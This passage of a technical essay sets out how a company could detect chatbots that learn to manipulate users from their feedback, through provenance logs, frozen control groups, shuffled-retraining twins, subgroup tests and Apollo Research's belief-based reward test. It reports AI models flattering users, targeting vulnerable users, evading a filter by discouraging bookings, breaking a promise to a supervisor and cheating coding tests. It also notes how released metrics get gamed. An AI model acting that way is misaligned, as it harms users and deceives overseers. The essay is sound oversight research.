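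For slow feedback loops, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is small but not necessarily too small for an A/B test to select. A test with about 14,000 users in each arm would detect a difference of that size four times out of five, while the open conversation's effect would require about 120. If the effect on return visits were a tenth as large as the effect on attitudes, the test would need about 1.4 million users in each arm, which the largest chatbots have. But the covert chatbot was trying to persuade people, and two ordinary candidates for release would probably differ much less in how they change their users. Differences in tone that please people immediately would usually decide the test.

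Williams and colleagues made the only attempt described here to train directly for longer-term results. They extended their conversations to as many as ten steps, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They call what their models learned "feedback gaming" instead of "tampering" because the models exploited simulated users' existing weaknesses without changing the users' preferences.

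Strong evidence shows that training on users' reactions teaches models to exploit those reactions within a conversation. The evidence covers several models and training methods, and it fits the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update. Nobody has yet shown a chatbot learning to change real users over weeks because the change later led to better reactions. Showing that would require an experiment that follows the same users throughout and compares a model trained on delayed reactions with one trained only on immediate reactions.

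## What monitoring would detect the change

A company that runs a chatbot could run much of that experiment itself, because it has the logs and old checkpoints and can randomise what users see. It would need to find out whether the model's outputs are used in later training or launch decisions, whether deployment changes the data, whether selection favours outputs for their effects, and whether the model has changed as a result. Each question needs its own measurement, because a company can retrain on users' reactions for a year without favouring anything harmful, and a model can become more flattering for reasons unrelated to its users.

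### Is the loop closed?

The easiest form of monitoring is good record-keeping. For each training example, the makers of the writing assistant would record which person or model version wrote it, what reaction followed, and which filter or reward model accepted it. For each release, they would record which candidates they compared and which live metrics they looked at. They would also need to keep the rejected replies and candidates, because they can't measure selection using only what was accepted.

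If the records contain a path from a deployed reply to a training set or a launch decision, the feedback loop is closed. The loop may still have no effect, for example when a thousand thumbs-ups are mixed into a billion examples. The records can also miss a path, such as a web page that contains one of the assistant's replies without attribution.

Data-influence methods estimate how much a particular example mattered. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, developed one for reinforcement learning that runs over several rounds. They define an example's influence as

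f(θ without the example) − f(θ),

where θ is the model's final parameters and f is any measurement of the model, such as how likely it is to open with praise. The exact value would require repeating the training without the example. RL-IF approximates it by following a small change in the parameters through all the later updates. The change has a direct effect on those updates, and it also alters how the model behaves and therefore what data it collects next.

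In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some examples looked harmful when Liu and colleagues considered only the next update but proved beneficial several rounds later. To check their estimates, they removed groups of examples from the training data of two simulated robots, retrained them, and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. The rank correlations were about 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method. These correlations are better but still too weak to identify which individual thumbs-ups made an assistant flatter its users.

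Leaving out the effect on later data hardly changed these correlations. That may not hold for a chatbot, because users may change how they respond from round to round, while a simulated robot's surroundings don't. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that was being trained to avoid toxic text. Dropping the examples that hindered this training made it more than three times faster. The rewards came from a classifier, so this experiment didn't involve user reactions either.

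*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a different method, which can find feedback loops that nobody has listed. Engineers add a little random noise to each published prediction and check whether later predictions move with it. Because the noise is unrelated to anything else, later predictions can follow it only through a feedback loop. The paper gives the example of a search engine whose classifier has learned that news pages get many clicks. When the engine features a page that the classifier considers news, the page gets more clicks, and the classifier becomes more confident. In a large system, where many classifiers feed into one another, engineers can't trace every such loop by hand.

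In the simplest case, raising today's prediction by some amount raises the next one by β times that amount. Regressing the later predictions on the noise gives an estimate of β with a standard error of about

s / (σ√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the later predictions, σ is that of the noise, and n is the number of predictions. Suppose the lender forecasts default rates for many groups of borrowers, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Each extra point on a forecast adds half a point to the next, so β is 0.5. With noise of two points, the lender would need about 800 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the loop. With noise of one point, it would need about 3,100.

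The writing assistant publishes words instead of numbers, but its makers could still randomise a harmless detail of its output. They might pick two equally good phrases for introducing a suggestion and, for each of several hundred topics, choose at random which one the assistant uses. If the next model tends to use the same phrase with the same topic, its predecessor's outputs must have reached its training. The test wouldn't show how they got there, or that the route favours any particular effect on users.

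### Does deployment change the data?

A company can find out whether a prediction changes its outcome by assigning predictions at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes how to do this before a model is trained, by giving random predictions to two groups and comparing their outcomes. Comparing people who received high and low forecasts of default risk from a real forecaster would not work, because a good forecaster gives high forecasts to people who would have defaulted anyway.

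If the lender published a forecast of 0 for some borrowers and 1 for others, 30% of the first group and 80% of the second would default. About 15 borrowers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the lender would be pushing some people into default. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65 would affect each borrower less, with default rates of 57.5% and 62.5%, but the same chance of detection would require about 1,500 borrowers in each group.

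Gower-Winter and Krempl's own formula gives sample sizes about half as large as these. It calculates the size at which a typical result just reaches statistical significance, so an experiment of that size would miss the effect about half the time.

They also tried the test on data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

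A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no influence, especially if its effects differ between people. If a high forecast pushed some borrowers into default and frightened as many others into paying, the overall rate would stay the same. An interval for the size of the effect is more informative than a yes-or-no result. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence intervals for the parameters of a model whose predictions change its own data, which is a different quantity. The stability check that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe does not measure the effect either, since the lender's forecast of 0.6 would pass it.

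Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask the broader question of how far a company could change its users if it tried. They define its performative power as

P = the maximum, over actions f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what she would do if the company took action f, and dist measures the difference. Because P is a maximum, an experiment on any single action gives a lower bound on P, and the investigator doesn't need to know what the company is trying to achieve.

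*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports such a bound for search engines, obtained without the companies' help. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half.

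Low performative power suggests that a company has little to gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to existing data has a loss at most 4LP higher than the lowest a company could reach by steering, where P is performative power and L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If the lender's forecasts could move the default rate by only one percentage point, steering could lower its squared error by at most 0.04. High power is much less informative. The lender could in fact cut the default rate from 60% to 30% by changing its forecast, which puts the limit at 1.2 or more, and the limit then rules nothing out because squared error can't exceed 1. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm, since a company may use its influence in ways that help people.

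Neither kind of experiment captures changes that take months. To detect those, the makers of the writing assistant could keep a random 1% of users on a frozen model, whose parameters and instructions stay fixed while everyone else gets updates. After six months, they could compare what the two groups ask for. The requests could differ because of the users' experience over those months, or because the two groups are responding to different models at the time. To separate these causes, the company would then give both groups the same model for a few weeks. Any difference that remains must come from their earlier experience.

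Members of the frozen group have spent six months with an assistant that flatters 10% of the time, so they can't serve as a comparison group without AI. The company must still count people who leave because the old model annoys them, or the two groups will no longer be comparable. The frozen group should include new users, because earlier versions may have lasting effects on existing users, as X's algorithm seems to have had. The company must also keep the group's chats out of training, or the updated model will partly learn from users of the frozen one.

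A frozen group of about 6,800 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the size that eight weeks of covert persuasion produced, if the comparison group were much larger.

These results can themselves be misused. Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the ways a company can optimise for the effects of its own model. If the product team sees that the updated assistant's users have become more dependent and also more loyal, it may choose the next version for the same effect. The company should therefore let the results block a release but never use them to choose which version to release.

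### Does selection favour effects?

Suppose the writing assistant sends 100,000 replies in a week, 10,000 of them flattering. Its makers keep 3,000 of the flattering replies and 18,000 of the others as training examples. Because they keep 30% of the flattering replies and 20% of the others, flattery rises from 10% of the replies sent to 14.3% of the new examples. This increase of 4.3 percentage points is the selection term of the Price equation.

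When developers turn reactions into a reward, comparing average rewards can wrongly predict how training will change the model. Shapira and colleagues show that the averages predict the direction of change only when training pushes lightly towards the reward. When it pushes harder, a few replies with very high rewards can reverse the direction. Suppose 10% of replies are flattering. Every plain reply gets a reward of 0.2, while 99% of flattering replies get 0 and the other 1% get 5, so flattery has the lower average, 0.05. If β, the strength of the push towards reward, is 0.1, the share of flattering replies falls slightly, to 9.9%. If β is 1, it rises to 18%. A monitor therefore has to weight replies the same way the training does.

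Some systems instead generate N replies and send the one with the highest reward. For these, Shapira and colleagues give the change in the share of agreeing replies as

N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where A is 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and U is the fraction of the model's replies that score no higher than this one. Raising N gives more weight to the very top of the reward distribution, so a developer who changes N has to repeat the calculation.

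A positive covariance doesn't show that flattery caused the retention. To test this, the company could write a flattering and a plain version of the same reply for a small share of requests, then choose at random which one the user sees. If retention is still higher among users shown the flattering version, they are responding to the flattery. Adding "bye" to randomly chosen replies could likewise have shown whether Meta AI's goodbyes led to more hearts.

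The company should also measure retention separately at each stage, so that it can exclude any filter that acts before users read the replies.

These calculations only work for behaviours the developer has already identified, and the harmful one may not be among them. A developer can look for it by training a classifier to distinguish kept replies from dropped ones and then reading the replies it classifies with the most confidence. This works for habits visible in a single reply, such as Meta's emojis. It would probably miss one that appears only over many conversations, such as gradually discouraging a user from asking her friends for advice.

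Launch decisions are harder to assess because there are few of them. If a company makes five releases and the more flattering of two candidates wins every time, chance alone would still produce that result 1 time in 32. Logs of individual users within each A/B test can help if the candidates differ in little besides flattery.

### Has the model changed because of effects?

The next model may not learn a behaviour that selection favours, and a behaviour can spread without selection. The most direct test of selection's effect is to train the update again with the reactions shuffled. The makers of the writing assistant would train both versions from the same checkpoint with the same prompts, replies and settings. One version would get the real reactions. For the other, the shuffled twin, they would reassign the reactions at random among replies to similar requests, so that a thumbs-up carried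 no information about the reply it was attached to.

Suppose 10% of the frozen model's replies are flattering, compared with 11% for the shuffled twin and 18% for the model trained on real reactions. The twin's one-point rise comes from other parts of retraining, such as learning from the assistant's own text. The remaining seven points come from the reactions. Training is partly random, so the company should repeat each training run several times and check that the seven-point gap is larger than the variation between repeats.

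A second twin can show whether the model has learned to target particular users. To train it, the company keeps each reply paired with the reaction it received but swaps the users' profiles between conversations. In Williams and colleagues' therapy simulation, where 2% of users rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit, the swap would scatter those rewards among profiles of every kind. A model trained on them could not use profiles to learn which users to encourage. If the harmful replies appear after training with real profiles but not with swapped ones, the model has been targeting users. A model could still learn to recognize those users from clues in the conversations, so a null result would not rule out targeting. Like Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, both twins break the link between an output and the reward for its effect.

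The gap between the real and shuffled versions includes everything the model learned from users' reactions, so the goodbyes would show up in it even if they had no effect on anyone. Both versions also learn from the same logged requests, which earlier models may already have changed. To reproduce several rounds of feedback, the company would have to deploy the shuffled twin to real users and collect new data. Each twin also costs about as much to train as the update itself, so a company that updates every few hours could afford one only occasionally, or with a smaller model.

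### Why averages hide a targeted change

A behaviour aimed at a few users can disappear in the overall average. Suppose the frozen model gives a bad reply in 0.5% of conversations. The updated model does the same for most people but gives bad replies half the time to a vulnerable 2%. The overall rate is then

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.49%.

A company needs about 1,600 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level. If it can pick out the vulnerable users, about 11 conversations with each model are enough. If it can recognise them only after drawing conversations at random, it has to draw about 550 per model to find 11.

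| Share of users affected | Conversations per model, all users together | Random conversations per model to find 11 from affected users |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 550 |
| 1% | 4,700 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 330,000 | 11,000 |

The numbers are based on the assumptions that each user has one conversation, that the company can reliably recognise a bad reply, and that it knows which group to examine. In one of Williams and colleagues' variations, the model told its targets apart by their favourite colour, which few developers would think to check.

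A company can search through many groups, but some will differ by chance. If it tests 50 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect two or three false alarms. A threshold strict enough to prevent most of these raises the number of conversations needed per group from 11 to about 25, which is still small. The company could also use half of its data to find suspicious groups and the other half to test them.

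### Does the model act on beliefs about what earns reward?

The twins show whether reactions changed the model's behaviour, but not whether the model now aims at good reactions or has only picked up habits that earned them. A belief-based test that Apollo Research developed with OpenAI bears on the second question. It trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader used in training rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reverse this. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, because a model might imitate descriptions of AI behaviour.

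Both copies then face a coding task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they need it to finish. Apollo Research ran this test on checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

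To compare behaviours that start from different base rates, Apollo Research uses the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln[0.87/0.13] − ln[0.09/0.91] ≈ 4.2.

The gap for the early checkpoint is about 0.7. The documents give the two parties opposite wishes because, in preliminary tests with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A change in behaviour therefore didn't show whose wishes the models were following.

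The test also picked out models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the documents changed which of two coding styles the grader preferred, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b shifted its use of that style by 33 percentage points on average, while the cheating version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points in the unmodified model to 15 in the cheating version.

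A company could adapt the test to deployment feedback by writing documents about what users' ratings reward. But the method has its weakest record in detecting whether a model seeks users' approval. Apollo Research trained three models to please a known party, and the one trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The o3 result also concerns training before release, so it doesn't show that deployment makes a model seek approval. A company would have to test the frozen model, the shuffled twin and the updated model to see whether only the updated one had become more sensitive to beliefs about users' ratings.

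Apollo Research suggests that a sudden rise in the gap during training could be an early warning that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend. A small gap is harder to interpret. The model may have failed to recall the documents during the task, or it may have recognised the test. It may also flatter out of a habit that users' rewards created, regardless of its beliefs about reward.

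### Slow effects, spoiled metrics and outsiders

If an effect on users grows steadily over eight weeks, it is only an eighth as large after one week. A one-week test would need 64 times as many users as an eight-week test to detect it. Waiting is usually more practical than adding that many users, so the frozen group should last for months even if the company releases a new model every few weeks.

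A measure also becomes less useful once developers use it to choose models. Suppose the writing assistant's makers block any release that praises too many drafts. A model that flatters by leaving out criticism will pass, and over several releases the score may look stable while the advice becomes less honest. In Williams and colleagues' booking simulation, a filter against false claims of success had a similar result, because the model learned to talk people out of booking.

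The company should keep at least one measure that nobody uses for training or choosing between candidates, such as a monthly reading of random conversations by people outside the product team. A growing gap between this measure and the official score would be a warning, as the gap between two win rates was for version 12 of Meta's character model. Counts of ordinary actions also help. For example, Cursor noticed its agent's evasive questions because the rate of edits was falling. Once the company changes training in response to a finding from the reserved measure, it has begun to optimise for that measure and should prepare a replacement.

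Outsiders can do much less. They can send the same prompts to each new version and record how the answers change. With users' consent, they could also use a browser extension like the one Mendler-Dünner and colleagues built to randomly add or remove a line of praise in a chatbot's replies and see how people respond. That would measure the chatbot's influence on volunteers, but it wouldn't reveal whether the company trains on the responses. Without the logs, they can't calculate retention or train a shuffled twin. Regulators and auditors would need access to the records, or the power to make the company run the comparison.

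### A minimal plan and a reason to stop

A company that trains on user reactions could cover all four questions with the following plan.

1. Before the first update, start recording where each training example came from and what informed each launch decision, and keep the rejected replies and candidates.
2. Keep about 1% of users, including newcomers, on a frozen model for at least six months.
3. In every training round, calculate retention for a fixed list of harmful behaviours, and confirm any large difference by randomising replies for a small share of users.
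4. Every few months, and before any major release, train a shuffled twin and a twin with swapped profiles. Compare both with the updated and frozen models, separately for each group of users.
5. Give an outside auditor the records and one measure that the product team doesn't see.

Belief-based tests would be a useful addition, but they are too new for a company to rely on.

If a harmful behaviour is clearly more common in the updated model than in the frozen one, the company should withdraw the update, whatever the cause. If the behaviour is more common in the updated model than in both the frozen model and the shuffled twin, in any group of users, and a fresh sample confirms the difference, the company should also halt all training on user reactions. It should decide which behaviours to check and how large a difference counts before it sees any results, while it has no popular release to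 defend. After a halt, it should go back to the frozen model, because the previous release may already have partly learned the behaviour. It should resume training on reactions only when it has changed the signal and a new comparison with a shuffled twin no longer shows the difference.
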